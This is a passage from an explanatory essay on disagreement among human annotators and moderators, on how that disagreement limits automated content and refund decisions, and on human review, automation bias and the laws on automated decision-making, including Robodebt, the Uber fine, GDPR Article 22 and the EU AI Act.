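Asking someone the same question twice exposes the noise in their answers, because the other influences on the answer stay the same. A stable tendency can come from a lack of knowledge rather than from values. In one of their illustrations, a person without medical expertise twice marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false. For subjective tasks such as judging hate speech, they offer another version of the model, in which each person has their own true label. They also provide a way to check which version suits a dataset better.

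*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of the noise. It covers 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of comments. When the researchers mixed 96 earlier comments back in, annotators repeated their own label 93.4% of the time.

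Suppose the three annotators differ only by noise, so that each has the same probability e of calling a given comment sexist. One person asked twice will give two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). Three people asked once will split with probability 3e(1 − e), which is one and a half times as large. Since annotators changed their answers 6.6% of the time, noise alone should have split the panel on about 10% of comments. It split on more than three times as many, so most of the disagreement seems to be stable. (The estimate is rough, because 96 comments is a small sample and some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers.)

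The three Moroccan annotators read the same comments under the same definition, but the share they labelled sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%. They probably had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. Inattention is unlikely to explain the gap, since every annotator in the study got at least 95% of the clear-cut test comments right.

Missing information can be just as important. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), annotators labelled about 8,000 tweets with and without the preceding messages in the thread. The share they called abusive fell from 18% to 10% with the thread visible, according to *Graphically Speaking* (2025). The same review describes an experiment on 250 Wikipedia comments in which context changed 5% of the labels, mostly from harmless to toxic, so more context doesn't always favour the person who posted. If a case didn't include enough information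 to decide it, the experts labelling it for *RuleSafe-VL* gave a final outcome only once they knew the missing audience or purpose.

### The ceiling on agreement

Disagreement limits how well any system can do, if doing well means agreeing with people. Suppose 60% of qualified people would remove a post. Software that removes it will agree with a randomly chosen one of them 60% of the time, and software that keeps it will agree 40% of the time. Software that removes it with probability r will agree with probability

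0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r

Expected agreement is highest when r = 1, where it equals 0.6. No single answer can do better, whichever model produces it. In general, if a share p of people would remove a post, the maximum expected agreement is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The maximum for a set of posts is the average of the maximums for each post.

If 60% of people would remove a post, a model that always removes it will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. A model that imitates the spread of human answers will remove the post only 60% of the time, so it will agree with a randomly chosen person 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The study of exceptions to rules scored its fine-tuned models on this kind of imitation.

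For the Arabic comments, the ceiling is 100% on the 65.9% of comments where the annotators were unanimous and two thirds on the rest, which averages 88.6%. The true ceiling is probably lower, because three people often agree by chance. If 60% of the population would flag a comment, a panel of three will still be unanimous 28% of the time, and the ceiling estimated from such panels will average 76% instead of 60%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with this kind of bias in estimates of how predictable emotion labels are, when those estimates are based on only a few annotations.

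Disagreement among people puts a ceiling on how often a model can agree with them individually, but that ceiling can move. If agents disagree because nobody has checked the delivery record, checking it may lead them to agree. The ceiling also applies only to agreement with individuals. A model could score 100% against majority labels, so a buyer should ask whether a vendor has measured agreement with individuals or with the majority.

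### What majority labels hide

Most datasets keep only the majority's answer. A comment that two of three annotators called sexist then gets the same label as one that all three called sexist, and a model that agrees with the third annotator counts as wrong.

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared GPT-5.6 Terra with two smaller Arabic models fine-tuned on majority labels. Measured against the majority label, all three were wrong on 30–45% of the comments that had split the annotators and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. A randomly chosen annotator would be wrong on a third of the split comments by the same measure, so many of the models' errors on those comments are no worse than one annotator disagreeing with the others.

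The models also differed in strictness, which the overall scores didn't show. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers, and AraBERT, the better of the Arabic models, scored 0.771. False positives made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors. It missed 3–11% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, while the Arabic models missed 12–26%.

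Many of the comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist were religious advice, such as one telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. Bazaid and Zubiaga looked at 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and both Arabic models got right. Of these, 35 prescribed religious practice or modesty, and all three annotators had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist. A platform that chose its model by macro-F1 would become stricter on religious speech without anyone deciding that it should.

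On the Moroccan test comments, the model's labels also matched those of the two stricter annotators 83–85% of the time and those of the most lenient one 73% of the time. For the Arabic models, the match rate differed by at most three points between annotators.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a more dramatic figure from earlier work on toxic comments. A classifier that had a ROC AUC of 0.95 against majority labels scored 0.73 once the labels of people outside the majority counted too. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Such comparisons use a technique called disagreement deconvolution, which *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) explains. It treats each annotator's stable opinion as the correct answer for that annotator, so the drop shouldn't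 come from people's passing inconsistencies.

### Disputed cases on Reddit

Unlike annotators, moderators who disagree can reverse each other's decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, drawn from five years of public moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, ending in November 2022. It defines a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took different actions on the same item.

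Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the actions. The paper describes this as one case in seven, but that overstates the share of cases, because a disputed case contains at least two actions and most other cases contain only one. The 578,251 disputed actions can belong to at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or 8%. Some cases may be undisputed only because nobody took a second look, so moderators could disagree on more than 8% of comments if they all saw every one.

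Some disputes have little to do with judgement. An automated filter in one community removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a term on a list meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics. Moderators also sometimes take down a whole thread and later restore it. Other disputes look more like real disagreements. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases with a stated reason, compared with 5% of undisputed ones, and whether a comment counts as trolling often depends on what the user intended.

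The paper's figures show that human moderators often reversed bots, but not how large a share of disputes this explains. The paper reports that 46% of disputed actions were in cases involving at least one bot, and that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. The first figure is a percentage of actions and the second a percentage of sequences, but the paper's discussion treats 87% as the share of all disputes that bots produce. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If both describe the same set of cases, the disputes among humans alone would have to average more than 25 actions each.

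The researchers then tested six language models on 24,000 cases. Half were disputed, and half of each group had ended in removal, so guessing would earn a macro-F1 of about 0.5. The models saw the community's name, description and rules, and the comment. The correct answer was whatever the last moderator had done. Three of the models scored as follows:

| Type of case | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini Flash | GPT-5 Mini |
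|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Undisputed, bot involved | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Disputed, bot involved | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

On cases where human moderators had disagreed, Llama, the best model overall, did no better than guessing. But disagreement alone doesn't explain the poor results. The models did just as badly on undisputed cases that a bot had handled, and they did nearly as well on disputes involving bots as on the easiest cases, though even their best scores were poor.

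A more likely explanation is that the comment alone often doesn't contain the reason for the decision. Human moderators argued over and finally removed the comment "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment", which breaks no obvious rule. The moderators could read the thread and look up the author, but a person shown only the comment would probably have done no better than the models.

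Alipour and colleagues suspect that more capable models may not solve the problem. That is convincing for models that see only the comment, but the study can't show how well a current model would do if it saw the whole thread. The study's communities were mostly political or controversial and had volunteered to publish their logs, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

Treating the last action as correct means choosing whose judgement counts. In 11,587 pairs of conflicting human decisions, the moderator who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting novices, but 51 days is not much extra experience, and a senior moderator may have the last word because of rank.

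### Choosing the jury

Developers can keep annotators' disagreement in the training data instead of reducing it to one label per item. With soft labels, the model learns the share of annotators who gave each answer. The model can instead learn to predict each annotator's answer separately, which preserves who disagreed as well as how many.

Gordon and colleagues built jury learning on the second idea. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Their model learned to predict any annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's past ratings, and characteristics such as age, race and politics. Whoever runs the system then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The software fills the 12 seats with randomly chosen annotators who match, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and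 takes the median of the 100 averages.

Suppose someone posts a joke about elderly drivers, and the model predicts an average rating of 0.6 from annotators under 35 and 2.0 from those over 65. The comment counts as toxic if the jury's average is above 1. A jury with nine younger and three older members gives

(9 × 0.6 + 3 × 2.0) / 12 = 0.95

and the joke stays up. If the operator gives one more seat to the older group, the result is

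(8 × 0.6 + 4 × 2.0) / 12 = 1.07

and the joke is toxic. Nobody's predicted opinion has changed. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which here is that single seat, so an operator can see how much depends on the composition.

How the jury combines its ratings also affects the result. Averaging gives weight to how strongly jurors feel. If each juror instead cast one vote, and all the older jurors voted "toxic" and all the younger ones "not toxic", the joke would stay up by 9 votes to 3 with three older jurors and by 8 to 4 with four.

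Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design a jury, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found among the dataset's annotators, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average they reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the annotators more than usual. Some of these decisions would probably have changed even without altering the jury's composition, because jury learning also predicted average ratings more accurately than the standard classifier did when the annotators stayed the same.

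The model's accuracy also shows how little a demographic label reveals about a person, since most of its improvement over the standard classifier came from information about the individual. The standard classifier, which ignores annotators, was off by 0.90 points on average when predicting individual ratings. A version of the model given only each annotator's groups was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61.

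Unlike real jurors, predicted jurors never hear each other's arguments. A juror who would change their mind after learning that the joke's author is 80 has no chance to do so. The method also gives the operator a great deal of power. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility.

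### Training on unaggregated labels since 2025

Newer systems can predict individual annotators' answers without a specially built model. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams predicted either the spread of labels or each annotator's answer, on tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm. One team (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) put ten of an annotator's past answers in a language model's prompt and asked it to answer as that person would. They found that this worked well, and that adding up the predictions gave competitive estimates of the spread. None of the competition's tasks involved deciding whether someone had broken a rule.

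*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that soft labels should be the normal way to train, since a classifier already outputs probabilities and reducing people's answers to a single label discards information it could use. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) addresses how to deliver the labels. A developer can give the model the share of people who chose each label, or show it individual labels drawn in the same proportions.

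Training models on annotators' disagreements has shown limited benefits. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained their Arabic models on majority labels, soft labels and individual annotators' labels, and found no clear difference in how well the models predicted the majority. In most comparisons, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on split comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models seem to have become less confident about all comments instead of learning which ones people disagree about.

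A platform that wants to send disputed cases to people would need a model that can spot them. None of the models did this reliably. The best scored 0.672 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while a simple model based on word counts scored about 0.6.

### Who should judge

Even if a platform could perfectly predict everyone's opinion of a post, it would still have to decide whether to remove the post. It could follow the judgement of the public, the community that the rule protects, its own trained staff or the author of the rule.

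Following the public makes most sense when a rule refers to what ordinary people find reasonable or offensive. It also means the operator doesn't have to favour one group. But the majority can outvote the people harmed most, and a model trained on the public's average view will represent some groups badly. In the jury study, the standard classifier's predictions were off by an average of 0.87 points for white annotators' ratings and 1.12 points for Black annotators' ratings.

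One reason to listen to the affected community is that its members may understand a comment that outsiders might misread. A gay man, for example, may recognise that another gay man is using a slur affectionately when an outsider would report it. Ten of the 16 moderators in the jury study gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted, and several said this was because those groups had relevant experience.

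But people within the same community also disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs that target gay people, Black people or women. Each participant belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur they judged, meaning that some members use it among themselves with pride or affection. Agreement was very low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs.

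Missing information could explain part of this disagreement, since a short post rarely reveals who is speaking to whom, but telling participants to assume that the author belonged to the community barely improved agreement. On whether to report a post as hate speech, alpha was 0.18 when they assumed the author was a member and 0.15 when they assumed the author was an outsider. The groups were tiny, and the researchers recruited them through networks for people who work in AI, so the figures are weak evidence of how divided these communities are in general. But they do show that an operator can't assume that two or three members of a group on a panel will represent the group's view.

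People affected by a decision also have a stake in the result. They include users whose posts a platform removes and customers whose refunds a shop refuses, and few shops would let customers alone decide what counts as original condition for a return.

Trained staff have less of a personal stake, know the rule and see many cases. They also agree with each other more, although *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argues that training increases agreement but loses meaningful differences in how people interpret speech. In a small example from *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether a post showed stigma for 62% of items. When a newcomer joined two of them in the next round, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the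 other two.

When a newcomer disagrees with experienced annotators, the newcomer may have misunderstood the task, or the experienced annotators may have settled into a habit that an outsider would question. Agreement figures can't show which explanation is right. Staff can also share a bias, as Florida's highway patrol officers did in the discounts they gave speeding drivers.

The rule's author can settle some disagreements by rewriting the rule. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement caused by unclear guidelines as noise, to be fixed by clarifying them, and separates it from disagreement caused by people's own beliefs. If half of the refund agents think an item damaged in the post still counts as being in "original condition", the company can say whether it does, and customers will hold the company responsible.

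A policy's author can also be a poor judge of how to apply it. A retailer has a financial reason to read its returns policy strictly, and the person who wrote the policy may never have considered the case at hand. An author can also write a rule that leaves the decision to other people. If a forum bans posts that its members find demeaning, the members' reactions determine whether a post breaks the rule, and an administrator who overrides them is changing the rule rather than clarifying it.

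An operator can rely on different groups for different questions. On a forum with a rule against slurs, the rule's author should decide whether reclaimed slurs are exempt, because that is a question about what the rule means. Moderators who can see the thread can best tell who was talking to whom. Members of the targeted group are better judges of whether a particular use demeans them.

If those members are divided, somebody has to decide how many objections it takes to remove a post. Removing a post when one third object protects the members who feel harmed, but it may silence others who use the word with pride. Gordon and colleagues want operators to publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it. The same should apply to the cut-off, which can change as many verdicts as the choice of jurors.

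## Human review of automated decisions

An organisation does not have to build all of its staff's judgement into its software if people review what the software does. For example, a forum that can't decide in advance whose interpretation of a slur to follow can still have a person look at the difficult posts. How much judgement review restores depends on when the reviewers see a decision, what they know and what they are allowed to change.

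At the shirt company, a human agent could approve each refusal before the customer hears about it. An agent could instead monitor the system, for example by reading a random sample of last week's refusals and correcting the policy text when a refusal looks wrong. Or the company could wait for customers to appeal and have an agent decide those cases again. Baseball's challenge format is also an appeal, but from a human umpire to a machine.

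Approval can prevent harm, but it takes a person's time on every case. Appeals take much less time because most people never appeal, but the original decision stands until the appeal is decided. A customer can usually wait a week for a refund, but a driver who loses access to a work account loses income from the first hour. Of the three, only monitoring can find errors after the event without a complaint.

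### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the company hires a reviewer to check that the model applied the policy correctly, using the same photo and policy the model saw. This reviewer will uphold the refusal of the shirt that arrived torn, because the shirt is not in its original condition, and so the review will add no judgement to the process.

A better-placed reviewer would have facts that the model lacked, such as the delivery record and the customer's account, and enough time to use them. Someone who has to clear 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, barely enough to read the customer's message.

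The reviewer also needs authority to depart from the rule. The Vermont clerk who turned away Senator Hunter's late petition did not believe they had any. A company can easily let its reviewers correct the model's mistakes without letting them make exceptions.

Finally, the reviewer's decisions have to change the system. If agents reverse 50 refusals of torn shirts in March and nobody edits the policy or retrains the model, the system will refuse the same kind of shirt in April. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers most of these conditions. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO's guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), advises organisations to give reviewers all the data the system used and any new evidence from the person affected. It adds that if reviewers regularly change decisions, the system itself may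 be faulty.

### Choosing cases by uncertainty

Escalation means passing a case from the automated system to a human decision-maker. Systems usually escalate the cases they are uncertain about. A classifier that scores claims from 0 to 1 might refuse those above 0.8, pay those below 0.2 and send the rest to a human agent. Developers can ask a language model how confident it is, or give it the same case several times and count how often its answer changes.

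These methods find the cases that the system treats as close, which may not be the ones it gets wrong. A confident error is a wrong decision made without sign of doubt, so it never reaches a person. In the torn shirt case, for example, asking one of the untrained models in the exceptions study ten times would probably produce ten refusals, because those models refused nearly every request. A method that looks for inconsistency won't detect that a model is consistently too strict.

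The remedy is to review some confident decisions at random. Suppose 2% of 10,000 confident refusals are wrong. A human agent who decides 300 of them afresh, chosen at random, can expect to find six errors, and the chance of finding none is only about 1 in 400. Correcting those six still leaves about 194 wrong refusals, so the company has to work out what the six have in common and look for other cases like them.

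Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to improve escalation by comparing models' reasons as well as their answers. They ran five GPT-5.4 Nano agents on each post, each prompted to stress a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove the post and wrote a justification.

Another model turned each justification into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers averaged the similarity of all ten pairs. They counted the agents as reasoning alike if the average was at least 0.72, and as agreeing if at least four of the five made the same decision. The test used 1,000 items from a collection of hate-speech annotations that keeps every annotator's ratings. The researchers measured human disagreement by the spread of those ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

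| Agents' justifications | Agents' decisions | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

The researchers were most interested in the last group. If the agents notice the same features of a post and still disagree about removing it, they may be weighing values differently, and a person should decide between those values. One post complained that an unnamed group had lost touch with reality and was destroying everything. All the agents noticed the degrading language and the political context, but those concerned with harm and community norms wanted to remove the post, while those concerned with free expression and the law wanted to keep it.

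The researchers then tested how well the method identified the quarter of items that annotators disagreed on most. They used AUROC, the same measure as the ROC AUC in the research on toxic comments. Here it is the chance that the method ranks a random item from the most disputed quarter above a random item from the rest, so guessing scores 0.5.

The method scored 0.72. Five simpler methods that also needed no labels on human disagreement scored between 0.61 (a single agent's stated confidence) and 0.68 (the difference between justifications alone). A classifier trained on 200 labelled items scored 0.73.

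The improvement from 0.68 to 0.72 is modest, and the researchers did not measure how much scores vary between runs. The improvement also depended on giving the agents different concerns. With five identical prompts, the method's F1 score was no higher than that of the difference between justifications alone. A platform would therefore have to choose the concerns carefully, since they determine which disagreements the system can detect.

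A platform would also have to decide how many cases its staff can handle. The agents split on 762 of the 1,000 items, so escalating every split would leave little automated. If the platform escalated only the 127 split items on which the agents reasoned alike, it could catch at most about half of the 250 most disputed items.

Confident errors can still occur with this method. When the agents agreed and gave similar reasons, which the researchers propose as grounds for an automatic decision, human annotators still disagreed considerably, by 0.59 on average. They disagreed much less when the agents reached the same decision for different reasons. The 0.59 figure comes from only 41 items, but five copies of one model could plausibly share a blind spot. The experiment also used human disagreement as its target, so it would not count cases where the annotators all agreed with one another and the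 agents were wrong.

### How much an appeal can correct

In an appeals system, reviewers see only the decisions that the people affected choose to contest. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 20,000 posts in a month. If users appeal 5% of those removals, reviewers see 1,000 posts. If the reviewers reverse 80% of the removals they see, 800 posts go back up and 19,200 stay down.

In general, if a share a of the people affected appeal and reviewers correct a share c of those cases, the number of N errors left standing is

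N × (1 − a × c)

Even with perfect reviewers, 19,000 posts would stay down. Raising the appeal rate to 25% without improving the reviewers would leave 16,000 down. A platform in this position gains more from making appeals easier than from making reviewers more accurate.

The platform could gain still more by treating the 800 corrections as a sample of its errors. Suppose 300 of them involved one phrase that the model misreads. The platform could search for every removal that phrase triggered and restore the posts without waiting for appeals. If the errors nobody appealed follow the same pattern, this would cover about 7,500 of the 20,000 errors. They may not, because people who appeal probably differ from people who don't.

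Appeal statistics are easy to misread for the same reason. If the platform removed a million posts that month, the 800 corrections amount to 0.08% of removals, although 2% of removals were wrong. The share of appeals that succeed does not measure the error rate either. If 4,000 authors whose posts did break the rules also appeal and lose, 16% of appeals succeed, whatever share of removals was wrong.

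On Reddit, human moderators often reverse bots' removals, and they can do so even if the poster does not know how to appeal. A benefits agency usually has nobody who can reverse automated decisions without an appeal. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) points out that a right to human intervention leaves people whom a decision has already harmed to seek that intervention themselves, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

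### Automation bias

A reviewer with the facts, the time and the authority to disagree may still accept whatever the machine produces. Researchers call this tendency automation bias and distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a moderator who reviews only flagged posts misses a threat the system did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a moderator upholds the removal of a post even though the thread shows it was a joke.

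Green cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people performed a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it did worse at monitoring than people who didn't, because they missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong recommendations when accurate instruments contradicted them.

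Similar behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. Green describes a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In other studies, training and explicit instructions to check the system did not eliminate the bias. Explanations of the system's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

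People can also err by overriding a system too readily. Judges in several parts of the United States regularly override software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, often to detain people it recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how good the review is. An agent who reverses 30% of refusals might be correcting a model that is too strict, or might be favouring likeable customers.

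One promising remedy is to ask reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the model's. At the shirt company, the agent would look at the photo, the policy and the delivery record, decide whether to give a refund, and only then learn what the model had decided. Green says this can improve how people work with algorithms. But it takes about as long as deciding the case without software, so a company would probably use it only for a sample of cases, or for those where a mistake would do serious harm.

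### Can review make a bad system look safe?

Green mainly argues against the belief that having a person in the process makes a risky algorithm acceptable. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, and that they help governments adopt flawed systems by appearing to solve the problem.

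Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that never does is useless. He argues that if the court did not trust the scores, it should have examined the program more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it.

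Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who buy a system to the people who use it. After a false facial recognition match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigators' sloppy work. The investigators were probably careless, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that its planned form of human review works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

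There are good replies to parts of this argument. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which algorithms often make more accurately than people do. People asked to correct a more accurate algorithm are likely to make its predictions worse. But when a shop wants to know whether its experienced agents would excuse a late return, the agents' own considered decision is the standard for judging the software.

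Reviewers also do better when they have information the system lacks. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by a tool that scores reports of abuse and neglect. Such staff can consider details of a report that the score leaves out. Similarly, an agent who can phone a customer has an advantage over a model that has only the photo.

Institutional oversight can't fully replace individual review. A public body that approves a benefits system cannot foresee every claimant who will deserve an exception. Green accepts that some people will still need to oversee algorithms and calls the possible improvement an open empirical question. His argument is strongest as a limit on what review can justify: if a system is too unreliable to use without constant correction, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

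### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an error can persist despite successful appeals. Centrelink, the government's benefits agency, based many payments on a person's fortnightly earnings, while the tax office held annual totals. Officers traditionally investigated mismatches between the two, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015 and became largely automated in 2016, the government passed this work to the recipients.

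People were asked to explain the mismatch, often from years earlier. If they did not answer or could not supply the details, the system spread their annual income evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as their actual earnings for each one.

Suppose someone claimed benefits for 13 fortnights without work and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging their annual income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The system would treat this as income they had hidden while on benefits, and would bill them for money they had been entitled to.

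The software did not follow the law, which required the agency to use a person's actual fortnightly income. A strict formalist would therefore have cancelled the debt. The officers who used to check payslips made sure the agency followed its own rule, as well as exercising whatever leniency they had.

Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and from 2017 several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings in the individual cases but kept averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal to a higher level, where a public decision could have settled the matter. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of them.

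The scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. In 2021, the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

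The tribunal members had the facts, the time and the authority to decide individual cases correctly, but the department did not have to apply their reasoning to the next case. This supports Green's preference for scrutiny before launch. Government lawyers had doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful, and a duty to publish the legal justification might have stopped the scheme before the department sent the first letter.

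### Uber's suspended drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low.

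Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that one ground for suspecting fraud was an unnecessary detour that raised the fare. The route alone may not show whether a detour was unnecessary. A driver might have avoided a closed road or followed the passenger's directions, and a person could have found this out by asking. The driver stopped earning through Uber as soon as the account closed, so a later appeal could restore the account but not, by itself, the lost income.

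Uber has appealed against the fine, and there is no final judgment. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber told reporters that it had stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, and that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek report, adds that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. The company also says that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 across Europe in 2021 because of low ratings.

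That figure covers only one ground for suspension in one year, and it leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The European Data Protection Board's summary does not give the number of mistaken suspensions or successful appeals. Either would help show how much harm the lack of review caused, and a platform that records the outcome of every appeal could supply both.

### What the law requires

The Dutch authority relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them as significantly. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention,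 express a view and contest the result.

The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, because a company could pay someone to click "approve" on everything. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed a related gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions, but banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases.

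The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee is involved at the end of the process. The court did not say how much independent thought by the employee would be enough to take it outside the article. In guidance quoted by Green, European regulators ask for oversight that is more than "a token gesture", but Article 22 itself does not describe what the person must consider.

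The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than small ones, to let users complain about a moderation decision for at least six months after it is made. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not solely by automated means. A person's mere presence is therefore not enough, but supervising a decision can involve much less than making it. The platform must reverse a removal if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the post was neither illegal nor against its terms, but it has no duty to excuse a post that did break them.

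Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals most directly with the conditions for good review. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop the systems. The article also names automation bias as something overseers must be able to stay aware of. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

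These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. The category includes systems used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and decisions about eligibility for public benefits. It does not include ordinary refund requests or content moderation. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 makes judgement possible but does not require the overseer to think afresh about each case.

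The UK has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions while defining human involvement more strictly. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the last of the changes took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances, though stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

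The same law sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision does not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. On that wording, the person would have no duty to use the opportunity.

For everyone else, the ICO's draft guidance comes closer to requiring judgement. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should weigh the relevant facts, understand the system's limits, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. In its example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the record and decides whether to issue a warning. Spot checks are not enough because they leave most decisions unreviewed, though they remain a good way to find confident errors.

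Many organisations seem to fall short of this. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator spoke to 30 employers and found that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. The guidance may change before it becomes final. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

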